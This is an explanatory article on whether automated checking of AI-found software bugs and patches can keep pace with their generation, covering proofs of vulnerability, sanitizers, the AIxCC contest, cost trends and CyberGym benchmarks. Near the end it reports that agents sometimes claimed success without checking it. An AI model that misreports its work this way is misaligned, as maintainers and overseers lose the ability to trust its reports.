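# Will automated checking of software bugs and patches keep pace with AI that generates them?

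## Claims, checks and three meanings of catching up

A software bug is a fault that makes a program do something its makers did not intend. It becomes a vulnerability when an attacker can exploit it, for instance to crash a server or read someone's password. Finding vulnerabilities used to take scarce expertise, so a program's maintainers received few reports and could check them by hand. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have ended that scarcity. They find suspected bugs in source code and write patches (changes to the code that should remove a bug) in far greater numbers than people can examine. Drawing on his years leading the security team of the Go programming language, Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the bottleneck is now working out which suspected bugs are real.

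Machines can do part of that assessment. The simplest method is to run the program on the input that supposedly breaks it. Fuzzing runs the program on many automatically varied inputs to provoke failures. Test suites check whether a patched program still behaves as before on the cases they cover, and a formal proof establishes that a program meets a stated requirement on every input. How far the effort of checking can be reduced depends on the claim being checked. A bug claim is the statement that some input makes a program misbehave. A patch claim is the statement that a code change removes a bug and breaks nothing else.

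### The life of one bug

Picread, an invented library, decodes image files for many other programs. An image file can include a caption, stored as its length followed by its text. Picread sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the text, then copies as many bytes as the stored length specifies without checking whether they fit. A 200-byte caption therefore overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the bytes carefully may be able to take control of the program.

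An AI model scans the source code and reports the missing comparison. A careful reporter attaches an image with a 200-byte caption. That image is a proof of vulnerability, or PoV, meaning an input that triggers the claimed bug when someone runs the program on it. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) awarded points for such inputs. The US defence research agency DARPA ran this contest from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Many security researchers say "proof of concept" for much the same thing. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, or CNCF, which hosts Kubernetes, advises reporters that maintainers will give low priority to any report without one.

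Next, someone has to reproduce the bug. Picread is a library and does not run by itself, so it needs a harness, a small program that feeds it inputs. According to Code Intelligence, a company that makes fuzzing tools, a harness is usually a function that receives a block of bytes and its size and calls the code under test. For picread, a few lines that pass a file's bytes to the decoding function would be enough. The same harness can be used for both fuzzing and reproduction. The *Glossary* of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, recommends using it for later regression tests too.

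The oversized caption may not crash picread, because the extra bytes may land in memory that nothing is using. Maintainers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to the compiled program and reports memory errors as they happen. In an example from LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation, a program reserves an array of 100 integers, releases it and then reads from it. The sanitizer stops the run and prints the type of error and where the code read, released and reserved the memory. On picread, it would print the line that copies the caption. Programs typically run at half speed under the sanitizer.

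A sanitizer is one kind of oracle, meaning any mechanism that automatically detects that a run went wrong. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) show why oracles are hard to obtain, using the example of a function that is supposed to tell whether a year is a leap year. Running it on 1900 is easy, but judging the answer requires already knowing that 1900 was not a leap year. Recognizing a crash as a failure requires no such knowledge, since hardly any program should crash, and this makes memory bugs the easiest case for automatic checking.

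Detecting other bugs requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. One line of the specification for picread might be "the decoded caption equals the caption in the file, and a caption longer than 64 bytes produces an error." *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes a bug that no crash detector would have caught, because the program ran without any error that a sanitizer reports. Google's Markup tool for Android let users crop images but left the cropped part in the file, so a person who shared a cropped photo of a credit card might have shared the whole card. Security researchers found this in 2023, five years after the tool's release.

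A false positive is a report of a bug that does not exist. Stenberg (2026) examined one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk on his work as lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl. The function named in the report did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session was made up. Other false positives take longer to identify. CNCF describes proofs of concept in which an AI model wrote code similar to the project's and attacked that code instead. For picread, this could be a harness that calls the copying routine directly with a length that the rest of the library would never pass to it. Oracles can also produce false positives. LLVM does not expect them from AddressSanitizer, but OSS-Fuzz warns that MemorySanitizer, a related tool that looks for uses of uninitialised memory, reports false crashes unless the maintainers build every library in the program with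 it.

Once the overflow reproduces, the maintainers still have to finish triage, which means deciding whether a report is real, new, security-relevant and urgent. Duplicate reports have become a problem because many people run the same tools over the same code. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) records that the company lowered three of its published totals in November 2026, mainly because many of its reported findings duplicated others it had reported. Anthropic also counts duplicates, and findings that maintainers decline to fix, as true positives, so a high true-positive rate can coexist with many reports that lead to no repair.

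Whether the long-caption bug in picread is a vulnerability depends on where the images come from. It is an ordinary bug if picread only ever opens icons that ship with a program, but a vulnerability on a website that accepts strangers' pictures. CNCF makes the general point that if software already requires root access, meaning full administrative control, a report that it can take privileged actions does not describe a vulnerability. A sanitizer's output does not show whether a bug is a vulnerability in these cases. Stenberg said that assessing each report takes hours to days, and that fixing a confirmed bug is usually quick.

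The fix for picread is one line that refuses the file if the caption's length is greater than 64. The maintainer runs the PoV again, gets an error message instead of an overflow, and runs the project's existing tests, which pass. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, calls a patch plausible when it passes both checks. The maintainers then merge the patch and publish a release, and every program that includes picread has to upgrade before its users are safe. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, an analysis by the security consultancy SRLabs, places most security work between finding a bug and shipping its fix. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a serious bug found by its model took two weeks on average to patch, and by convention finders wait 90 days before publishing the details.

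### Why one example proves a bug and none proves a patch

The picread patch is plausible but wrong. The caption length is a signed number, so a file can set it to −1, which passes the new check because it is not greater than 64. The copying routine handles only non-negative numbers, so it treats −1 as an enormous one. Memory still overflows, even though the PoV no longer works and every test passes.

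The two kinds of claim differ in logical form. Let $V(P, w)$ mean that running program $P$ on input $w$ produces the overflow. The bug claim is

$$\exists w\; V(P, w),$$

The bug claim is "there is an input that overflows", and one such input proves it. Write $Q$ for the patched program. The patch claim is that no input overflows any longer, $\forall w\, \neg V(Q, w)$, and that $Q$ gives the same result as $P$ on every input that $P$ handled properly. Both parts cover all inputs, so the file with −1 refutes the claim, but a million harmless files would not prove it.

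False bug claims take a lot of work to refute for the same reason. To refute the claim that picread overflows, a maintainer has to show that no input makes it overflow, and failing to reproduce the bug does not show that. Sometimes a glance is enough, as with curl's nonexistent function. Otherwise, the maintainer has to rule out every input because of a stranger's guess. SRLabs recommends not accepting a finding as work until it comes with a minimal reproducer, a failing test, or an argument that untrusted input can reach the faulty code. This rule shifts the work of producing the missing example to the reporter.

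Better AI does not remove the asymmetry. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, consider a system that proposes inputs, runs the program on each, and gives up after a fixed number of attempts. When such a system reports an exploit, it is always correct. But Kang and Kim prove that, however good the proposer is, the system wrongly reports no exploit for infinitely many programs that have one. The theorem concerns all possible programs at once and does not rule out determining whether a particular program has an exploit. A better proposer also finds more of the real exploits in the same number of attempts, which matters a great deal in practice. Even so, an unsuccessful search does not guarantee that no exploit exists unless someone can show in advance how far the search has to go.

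In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) made the corresponding point about ordinary testing, which can reveal bugs but cannot show that none are left. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all $2^{54}$ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor that checks a billion products a second would need about seven months, so faster hardware does make some exhaustive tests practical. A 64-bit multiplier has $2^{128}$ possible pairs, which is still far too many to try.

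Testing does amount to proof when there are few enough inputs to try them all, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains. If picread's caption length occupies two bytes, it has 65,536 possible values, and a machine could try them all in moments and hit the −1. Those tests still wouldn't cover a file with, say, two captions.

For larger input spaces, a claim about all inputs needs a proof. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are programs that check a mathematical proof step by step, and Kang and Kim stress that the check is equally reliable no matter who or what wrote the proof. Like a PoV for a bug, a proof is a single finite object that a machine can verify. But someone must first write the specification, and Böhme points out that a proof shows only that the stated properties hold within a model of the system, if the stated assumptions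 are met. For example, a proof that picread never writes outside its 64 bytes would also hold for a version that garbled every caption.

The AIxCC organisers awarded one or two points for a PoV and three to six for a patch. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the developer time each submission saves, since a PoV only proves that the bug exists. The organisers also validated the patches by hand after the contest because, as *PatchIsland* notes, a correct patch must do more than suppress the PoV and pass the tests.

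### Cost, backlog and errors

Generation cost is the computing, model fees and labour needed to produce one claim. Checking cost is the machine time and human time needed to settle whether the claim is true. Stenberg quotes an example from the security vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them, at half an hour of an engineer's time each, came to $128,000. Each claim therefore cost about 9 cents to generate and $36 to check, a ratio of roughly 400. The half hour is the vendor's assumption, but it is shorter than the hours to days that curl's reports take.

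Checking can catch up with generation in three senses:

- On cost, it catches up if the checking cost per claim falls by at least the same factor as the generation cost over the same period.
- On backlog, it catches up if people and machines settle claims at least as fast as new ones arrive, so that the stock of claims not yet settled or fixed stops growing.
- On errors, it catches up if the mistakes that slip through, such as real bugs dismissed and wrong patches released, stay at a level that the software's users can tolerate.

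Checking can catch up in any one of these senses while falling behind in another. Suppose picread's maintainers can spend $2,500 a month on checking and can tolerate five wrong verdicts a month. One verdict in 100 is wrong when a person reviews each claim, compared with one in 20 when only automatic tests decide.

| Situation | Cost to generate a claim | Cost to check it | Claims arriving per month | Claims settled per month | Wrong verdicts per month | Where checking falls behind |
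|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | $100 | 20 | 20 | 0.2 | – |
| Both costs fall tenfold | $1 | $10 | 400 | 250 | 2.5 | Backlog |
| The same, without human review | $1 | $5 | 400 | 400 | 20 | Errors |
| Generation falls a hundredfold, checking by half | $0.10 | $50 | 40 | 40 | 0.4 | Cost |

When both costs fall tenfold, checking keeps pace on cost. But cheaper claims arrive in greater numbers, and the budget covers only 250 of the 400 that arrive each month, so the backlog grows by 150 a month. Dropping human review clears the backlog but lets through 20 wrong verdicts a month. In the last case, checking falls far behind on cost, but this hardly matters because so few people send claims to picread that the maintainers can settle them all.

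The backlog is the easiest of the three to observe from outside. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight. Some disclosures were recent and Anthropic may have missed some fixes, so the true share is probably higher. Errors are much harder to count, because records list a wrong patch as a fixed bug until someone finds an input that defeats it.

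## How fast the cost of producing bug reports and patches is falling

Finding picread's missing comparison used to take a skilled, patient person reading the decoder line by line. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and act on the results, can now do much of that work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the procedure used at Anthropic. The agent works in an isolated environment that holds the source code and a running copy of the program. Before the search starts, the model rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. In picread, a file of constants would get a 1, and the file that decodes strangers' images would get a 5. Separate agents then take one file each, starting with the highest-rated, so that hundreds of runs do not all return the same bug.

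Each agent reads the code, picks a suspicious function and guesses what could go wrong, for instance that a long caption overflows the 64 bytes. It tests the guess by running the program, then refines or drops the guess. It finishes by either saying it found no bug or submitting a report with a PoV and the steps to reproduce it. Another agent reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting, which filters out faults that would affect hardly anyone. To produce a patch, an agent edits the code and rebuilds the program until the PoV no longer works and the tests pass.

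Every step uses tokens, the fragments of words that AI companies charge for when a model reads or writes. People still have to choose what to scan and get the project to build, but Carlini and colleagues report that almost all the bugs they found came from runs where nobody intervened after the first prompt.

### What a scanning campaign costs

In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues published costs for Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had just released to selected partners. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the bug's cost has to include the runs that found nothing. If "several dozen" means about 50, each finding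 cost up to $400. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost roughly $10,000. For comparison, AIxCC's finalists spent about $152 per task in 2025.

These findings cost thousands of times more than the 9-cent claims in the Contrast Security example. Part of the reason is that a $400 claim comes with evidence from running the program, so some of the checking is already done, whereas a 9-cent claim may be based only on a model's reading of source code. Another reason is that experts and fuzzers had searched OpenBSD and FFmpeg for years, so the remaining bugs were hard to find.

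Campaigns differ so much that they show a trend only when someone repeats one on the same code. Carlini and colleagues came close to this by running each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program, in about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects. Two earlier Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two least severe classes. Mythos Preview produced 595, 2.2 to 2.4 times as many. The cost per crash therefore fell only if a Mythos run cost less than about twice as much as a run of either older model.

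### Claims, true claims and new true claims

The cost of a claim also depends on which claims count. Suppose a campaign costs $C$ and produces $N$ claims, of which a share $t$ are true, and a share $n$ of the true ones are new to the maintainers. Then

$$\text{cost per claim} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{per true claim} = \frac{C}{tN}, \qquad \text{per new true claim} = \frac{C}{ntN}.$$

Suppose someone scans picread and the programs that include it, then repeats the scan a year later with a cheaper and better model. By then many other people are scanning the same code, and maintainers have not yet fixed most of the bugs they know about. The numbers are invented.

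| | First scan | A year later | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the scan | $1,000 | $100 | 10-fold |
| Claims | 500 | 500 | – |
| True claims | 100 | 400 | – |
| New true claims | 50 | 20 | – |
| Cost per claim | $2 | $0.20 | 10-fold |
| Cost per true claim | $10 | $0.25 | 40-fold |
| Cost per new true claim | $20 | $5 | 4-fold |

As accuracy improves, the cost per true claim falls much faster than the cost per claim. Duplicates have the opposite effect, and in this example they cancel most of the gain.

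False reports are already a small part of the cost for some kinds of bug. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, confirmed all 112 bugs that Carlini and colleagues found with Opus 4.6 and reported to it. The researchers concentrated on memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer distinguishes real ones from false ones almost perfectly. It can't do this for logic bugs like the one in Google's Markup tool.

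The record across many open-source projects is a little worse. By May 2026, Anthropic and outside security firms had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, so the cost per real finding was about 1.1 times the cost per finding. They confirmed only 1,094 as high or critical, which raises the multiplier to about 1.6 for serious findings. Neither multiplier accounts for duplicates, which running the program does not reveal, because a PoV works whether or not someone has already reported the bug.

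### The volume of claims

Mozilla's counts largely avoid this problem because they cover vulnerabilities that it found and fixed. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. If Mozilla had spent the same amount on both searches, the cost per vulnerability would have fallen more than tenfold in about two months. But a larger search would also have found more bugs, so the increase alone doesn't show how much the cost fell.

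Other organisations saw similar jumps. Anthropic's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software in about a month, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities by May. By then, curl was receiving reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026).

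The number of patches has also grown. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, its users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

Some of this volume probably comes from a one-time backlog of bugs that built up over decades and were found in the first scans with a strong model. The OpenBSD bug was 27 years old, and one of the FFmpeg bugs was 16. Once maintainers fix those bugs, another scan of the same code will have fewer left to find, and the cost per new true claim could rise even while model prices fall. New code and stronger models have the opposite effect because they give scans more bugs to find.

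### The price of a fixed level of ability

Model prices show a clearer trend than volume does because they don't depend on how much anyone chose to scan. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks (standard tests) at different dates. The cost of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

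In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of doctorate-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when that score first becomes attainable, at 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

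Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and none involves finding bugs. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which includes software engineering benchmarks, found that the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, or by half every 3.6 to 5.2 months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to early 2025, found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark.

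All of these figures may be too optimistic for bug hunting. Many cheap models are distilled, meaning they learned from the output of larger ones, and Epoch AI notes in an essay that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Epoch AI also suggests that models below a certain size may never become strong agents, regardless of training. An agent searching picread has to read several files and keep track of a guess through many steps, which is harder than answering an exam question.

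*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. Zhu built a price index for the whole market from 21,024 posted prices and a measure of ability fitted to benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, which implies a halving time of 16 months, with a statistical uncertainty range of about nine months to more than six years. Half of the decline came in two months, when cheap new models entered the market, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, but that result depends on token counts measured once, in mid-2026, and applied to every earlier month.

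The estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu averages over models of every quality. Epoch AI's method suits someone who only wants to find bugs like picread's missing comparison and can switch as soon as a cheaper model finds them. Finding another bug like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD takes one of the strongest models on sale, and Zhu notes that new models usually launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass. Buyers of the strongest models can therefore find harder bugs over time, but they pay about the same price per token.

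### Longer tasks

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures this growth in reach with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for the period since 2023 and 196 days over its whole record.

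The cost of a bug claim drops suddenly when agents' horizon reaches the time an engineer needs to find that kind of bug. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs 20 hours, so each bug costs $2,000. An agent with a 20-hour horizon can find such a bug in half its runs, so at $50 a run the average cost is $100, a 20-fold fall. After that, the cost falls only as fast as the price of that level of ability. The horizon's doubling time is therefore not a halving time for cost, and multiplying the horizon and price trends together would count the same improvement in models twice.

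The doubling time is also better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers took. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty, since going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

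Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than benchmarks. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. This objection is weaker for bug claims than for most work, because a crash immediately confirms that the agent has succeeded. It applies more to patches, because passing the tests is weaker evidence of a correct patch than a crash is of a bug.

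### How quickly generation cost halves

| Estimate | What it holds constant | Fall in a year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Score on mathematics, science and game benchmarks | 13-fold | 3.3 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score, including software engineering | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Zhu | Quality of models across the market, per token | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

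For bugs of a kind that models can already find, a reasonable range for the halving time of generation cost is 3 to 16 months. The best single guess is 5 months, which means the cost falls about fivefold a year. This guess is near the slow end of the estimate that includes software engineering, because benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of cheap models and because prices fall more slowly once an ability is a year or two old. There is perhaps a one in four chance that the true halving time is outside the range. It could be shorter for a newly acquired ability, or longer if the flat prices that Zhu found in early 2026 persist.

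The estimate covers model fees, which are only part of the cost. If preparing a project takes $200 of an engineer's time and the scan costs $2,000 in fees, a tenfold fall in fees reduces the total from $2,200 to $400, or 5.5-fold. The estimate also applies to true claims when a sanitizer can confirm them, because nearly all of those claims are already true. It does not apply to claims that are both true and new, because their cost also depends on how many other people are scanning the same code and how many bugs remain in it.

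## Checking a claimed bug by running the program

Suppose the report about picread's long captions arrives with an image attached. The maintainer first has to build the version of picread named in the report, since older code may not contain the bug yet and newer code may already contain a fix. The build also needs the right harness and sanitizer. The AIxCC rulebook (AIxCC, 2025) required competitors to name the harness, sanitizer, fuzzing engine and processor type with every PoV, and to include the exact bytes of the input.

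Building the program is usually the slow part. When Zhang and colleagues timed the contest's projects on a 128-core machine, builds took from 16 seconds for a version of the networking library Mongoose to 492 seconds for the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. If such a machine rents for $6 an hour, a build costs between 3 and 82 cents. Maintainers can reuse the build for every later report on the same version.

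The maintainer then runs the harness on the image and checks whether the sanitizer reports an error. One crash is not quite enough, because some bugs depend on timing or on what happens to be in memory, and maintainers can't reliably test a fix against an intermittent crash. AIxCC's organisers ran each input 100 times by default. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a bug-reproducing agent whose surrounding software resubmits each successful input a few times and rejects it if the crash does not recur.

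A repeatable crash proves that picread has a bug, but not necessarily the one in the report. If the report describes an overflow in the caption code and the image crashes the colour decoder, the claim about captions is still unproven. Maintainers usually compare the report with the stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. The NVIDIA agent has a second model make a similar comparison. *CyberGym* (2025) grades AI agents with a stricter method, running the input on the program before and after a known fix. If only the older version crashes, the input triggers the bug that the fix removed. This method needs an existing fix, so it suits old bugs better than new reports.

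Finally, the maintainer has to recognise duplicates, because many different images can trigger the same missing comparison. The quickest way is to group crashes by stack trace. Another is to apply a patch and see which PoVs stop working, which four of the seven AIxCC finalists did to avoid submitting several patches for one bug.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

Teams in AIxCC automated the whole procedure. A semifinal in August 2024 reduced the field from 42 teams to seven. In the 2025 final, the seven teams' programs, known as cyber reasoning systems, ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges, which the organisers had made from real open-source projects such as curl and Wireshark. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on model fees. A system had 12 hours to search a whole project, or six hours to examine only a recent change.

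The organisers planted 63 bugs, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java. They wrote most of them by hand so that the models could not have been trained on them. Systems could also score by finding bugs that nobody had planted. The rulebook defines a vulnerability as a flaw that enables a crash reachable through one of the supplied harnesses. This made automatic judging possible by settling in advance whether a crash counts as a security problem, which real maintainers have to decide case by case.

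Besides PoVs and patches, teams could score up to one point for a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. The value of all three fell steadily to half by the deadline. Teams could also submit a bundle, which linked a PoV, a patch and a report that concerned the same bug. A bundle earned up to seven points if every link was right and lost points if any link was wrong. The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy factor. If $r$ is the share of a team's counted submissions that were accurate, the factor is

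$$1-(1-r)^4.$$

A PoV that did not reproduce lowered a team's accuracy, $r$, while a working duplicate had no effect on it. The penalty was mild until accuracy got very low. A team lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy, 6% of its points at 50%, and 13% at 40%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers wanted to discourage spam without discouraging experiments. Maintainers who read reports by hand could not be as lenient, since at 50% accuracy half of their reading time would go on false reports.

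Even the mild penalty changed the ranking. Team Atlanta, the winner, reported an overall accuracy of 91% for itself and 44% for Theori, another finalist. Theori lost 16.3 points to the penalty and finished third, 8.7 points behind the security company Trail of Bits.

### The rise from semifinal to final

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 86% of the planted bugs in the final (54 of 63) and patched 68% (43 of 63). In the semifinal, they found 37% (22 of 59) and patched 25% (15 of 59). DARPA first counted 70 planted bugs in the final, which made the results 77% and 61%, but later corrected the total to 63, the number that Zhang and colleagues also use. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the bugs that teams identified, but it is a share of all 63. The teams patched 80% of the 54 bugs they found.

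The systems clearly improved, but the two rounds also differed in other ways. The semifinal used five projects and a tightly restricted computing environment, and a team could submit a patch only for a bug it had already proved. In the final, the systems ran on cloud machines with generous budgets, and teams could submit patches without PoVs. The 86% is also the combined result of seven systems. Team Atlanta proved the most bugs, 43, including real bugs as well as planted ones. Several systems broke down partway through, so a more reliable system could have done better with the same techniques. But many of the planted bugs were easy, since an ordinary fuzzer could find about half of them.

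### What the $152 figure measures

DARPA's announcement gives an average of $152 per task, but Carney's slides from the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, define the number as the cost per task success. A success could be a PoV, a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle. Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, gives the total spending as $359,000.

At $152 each, $359,000 pays for about 2,360 successes. But the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues list work out to only about 430 correct submissions of all kinds, excluding duplicates. The larger number probably includes repeat PoVs for bugs that a team had already proved. The teams submitted 2,519 PoVs, and the system of one finalist, Lacrosse, generated more than 1,200 for a single bug before it ran out of resources.

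| What the $359,000 bought | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Successes as DARPA counted them | about 2,360 | $152 |
| Correct submissions without duplicates | about 430 | $835 |
| Planted bugs found by at least one team | 54 | $6,650 |
| Planted bugs patched by at least one team | 43 | $8,350 |

The last two rows overstate the cost of finding a bug with a single system, because seven teams searched the same code. They also leave out the 18 real bugs that DARPA counted. Adding those to the 54 planted ones lowers the cost per bug found to about $5,000. Each team's own spending is a better guide to the cost of running one system. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that it spent $39,600, found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19, which comes to about $1,400 per bug found. Team Atlanta spent $103,300, or about $2,400 per bug found. Both figures include spending on patches and on code where the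 systems found nothing.

Most of the $359,000 went on computing. Model fees were only $82,000, so a tenfold fall in model prices would have cut the total by about a fifth. The full $359,000 paid for producing claims and the evidence for them. Reproducing an existing PoV costs little more than the build, which is under a dollar even for Wireshark. The $36 per claim in the Contrast Security example paid for an engineer's time.

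### Reports without a PoV

AIxCC also tested how well teams could judge claimed bugs without a PoV. During the final, the organisers sent them 13 alerts in SARIF, a standard format for reports from code-analysis tools. Each alert described a suspected bug at a particular place in the code. The teams had to decide whether each alert was valid, and eight of the 13 were.

Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits looked for a PoV that matched the alert. They submitted a verdict of "correct" if they had one and otherwise submitted nothing. They could therefore confirm valid alerts but never reject invalid ones, because failing to find a PoV doesn't prove that an alert is invalid. Trail of Bits submitted a verdict on only one alert, and that verdict was right.

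Two of Team Atlanta's eight verdicts were wrong because the team matched genuine PoVs to invalid alerts. The same could happen with picread if the alert were that the caption code reads memory after releasing it. The image with the 200-byte caption crashes that code, but by writing too much, which is a different fault. Under the rules, teams had to judge only the type of bug and the place given in the alert.

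Two other teams, 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish, asked a language model to judge the alerts, so they could reject alerts as well as confirm them. They got 10 and 9 of the 13 right. A team that called every alert valid would have got 8 right, so the models' judgement added little, although 13 alerts are too few to measure it well. Theori treated an alert as invalid if it matched none of the suspected bugs in its database, and changed the verdict if new evidence turned up. Fewer than two-thirds of its verdicts were right.

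Linking evidence is much easier when the PoV comes first. Teams submitted 99 bundles, and 91 were correct. Of the other eight, seven contained a failed patch and only one paired items that did not belong together.

### When a real bug does not reproduce

Some systems discarded working PoVs because they tried each input only once. One planted bug in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux computers, caused a crash only the second time the program processed the input. The organisers caught the crash because they ran the input 100 times. A maintainer who tries a reporter's file once and closes the report would make the same mistake.

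The wrong sanitizer can also miss a bug. A planted bug in the video decoder dav1d made a calculation exceed the largest number its variable could hold. AddressSanitizer does not detect this error, but UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer does. Only Trail of Bits's system handled the bug successfully. Trying several sanitizers is an easy remedy, but each needs its own build.

Builds can fail too. Wireshark produces 47 harnesses of about 455 megabytes each, which used up the disk space or memory of some systems. The systems' standard setup did not work with other projects that used their own fuzzing tools.

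Removing duplicates led to both undercounting and overcounting. The network program shadowsocks-libev had five planted overflows on different lines of one large function. Systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as one bug and missed points for the other four. Lacrosse compared only the input files, so it could count every slightly different file as a new bug. Grouping by patch would not have solved the problem, because some teams fixed all five overflows with a single patch. How many bugs the function contained depends partly on what the count is for. The contest counted five, but a maintainer who has to write one fix may prefer to count one.

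Timeouts are especially hard to tell apart. A harness for the Java library PDFBox had six planted bugs that made the program run too long or use too much memory. These failures leave similar traces, and the easiest one to trigger kept stopping the search before it could reach the others. A maintainer who sorted the crashes by trace might close several real reports as duplicates.

### Turning a description into a working input

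AI agents can now write many of the missing PoVs. The CyberGym benchmark contains 1,507 tasks from 188 open-source projects. In each task, an agent receives a program's source code and a short description of a known vulnerability, and must produce an input that triggers it. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9% of the tasks when the benchmark appeared in June 2025. Mythos Preview solved 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since reported more than 90%.

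The security company depthfirst argues that the remaining failures are mostly noise. Some come from mismatched sanitizers, descriptions that disagree with the fix, or inputs that trigger a different bug. Going from 90% to 95% may therefore only mean that a company has tuned its agent to the benchmark.

Later benchmarks give the agent less help. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) withheld the bug's description, so the agent had to find a bug, trigger it and patch it, with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes. GPT-5.4 triggered a crash in 67.9% of 920 tasks. Its patch passed every automatic check, including the project's tests, in 65.9% of tasks, but also stopped the crash the benchmark had on record in only 22.2%. So in most of its successes, it had found and fixed a different bug. Fixing any real bug makes software safer, but a crash from a different bug doesn't show whether a particular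 bug report is correct.

Claude Opus 4.6 triggered a crash in 39.7% of tasks with the $10 limit and in 66.3% without it, so a failure may only mean that the budget ran out. Shi and colleagues also found that agents sometimes claimed success without checking it. A program that the agent cannot edit should therefore run the final test.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Best result |
|---|---|---|
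| CyberGym, June 2025 | Code and a description of the bug | 17.9% |
| CyberGym, 2026 | The same | Above 90% |
| CyberGym-E2E, 2026 | Code only | 67.9% (any crash) |
| CyberBench, November 2026 | Code only for finding; code, PoV and crash report for patching | 80.4% (both parts combined) |

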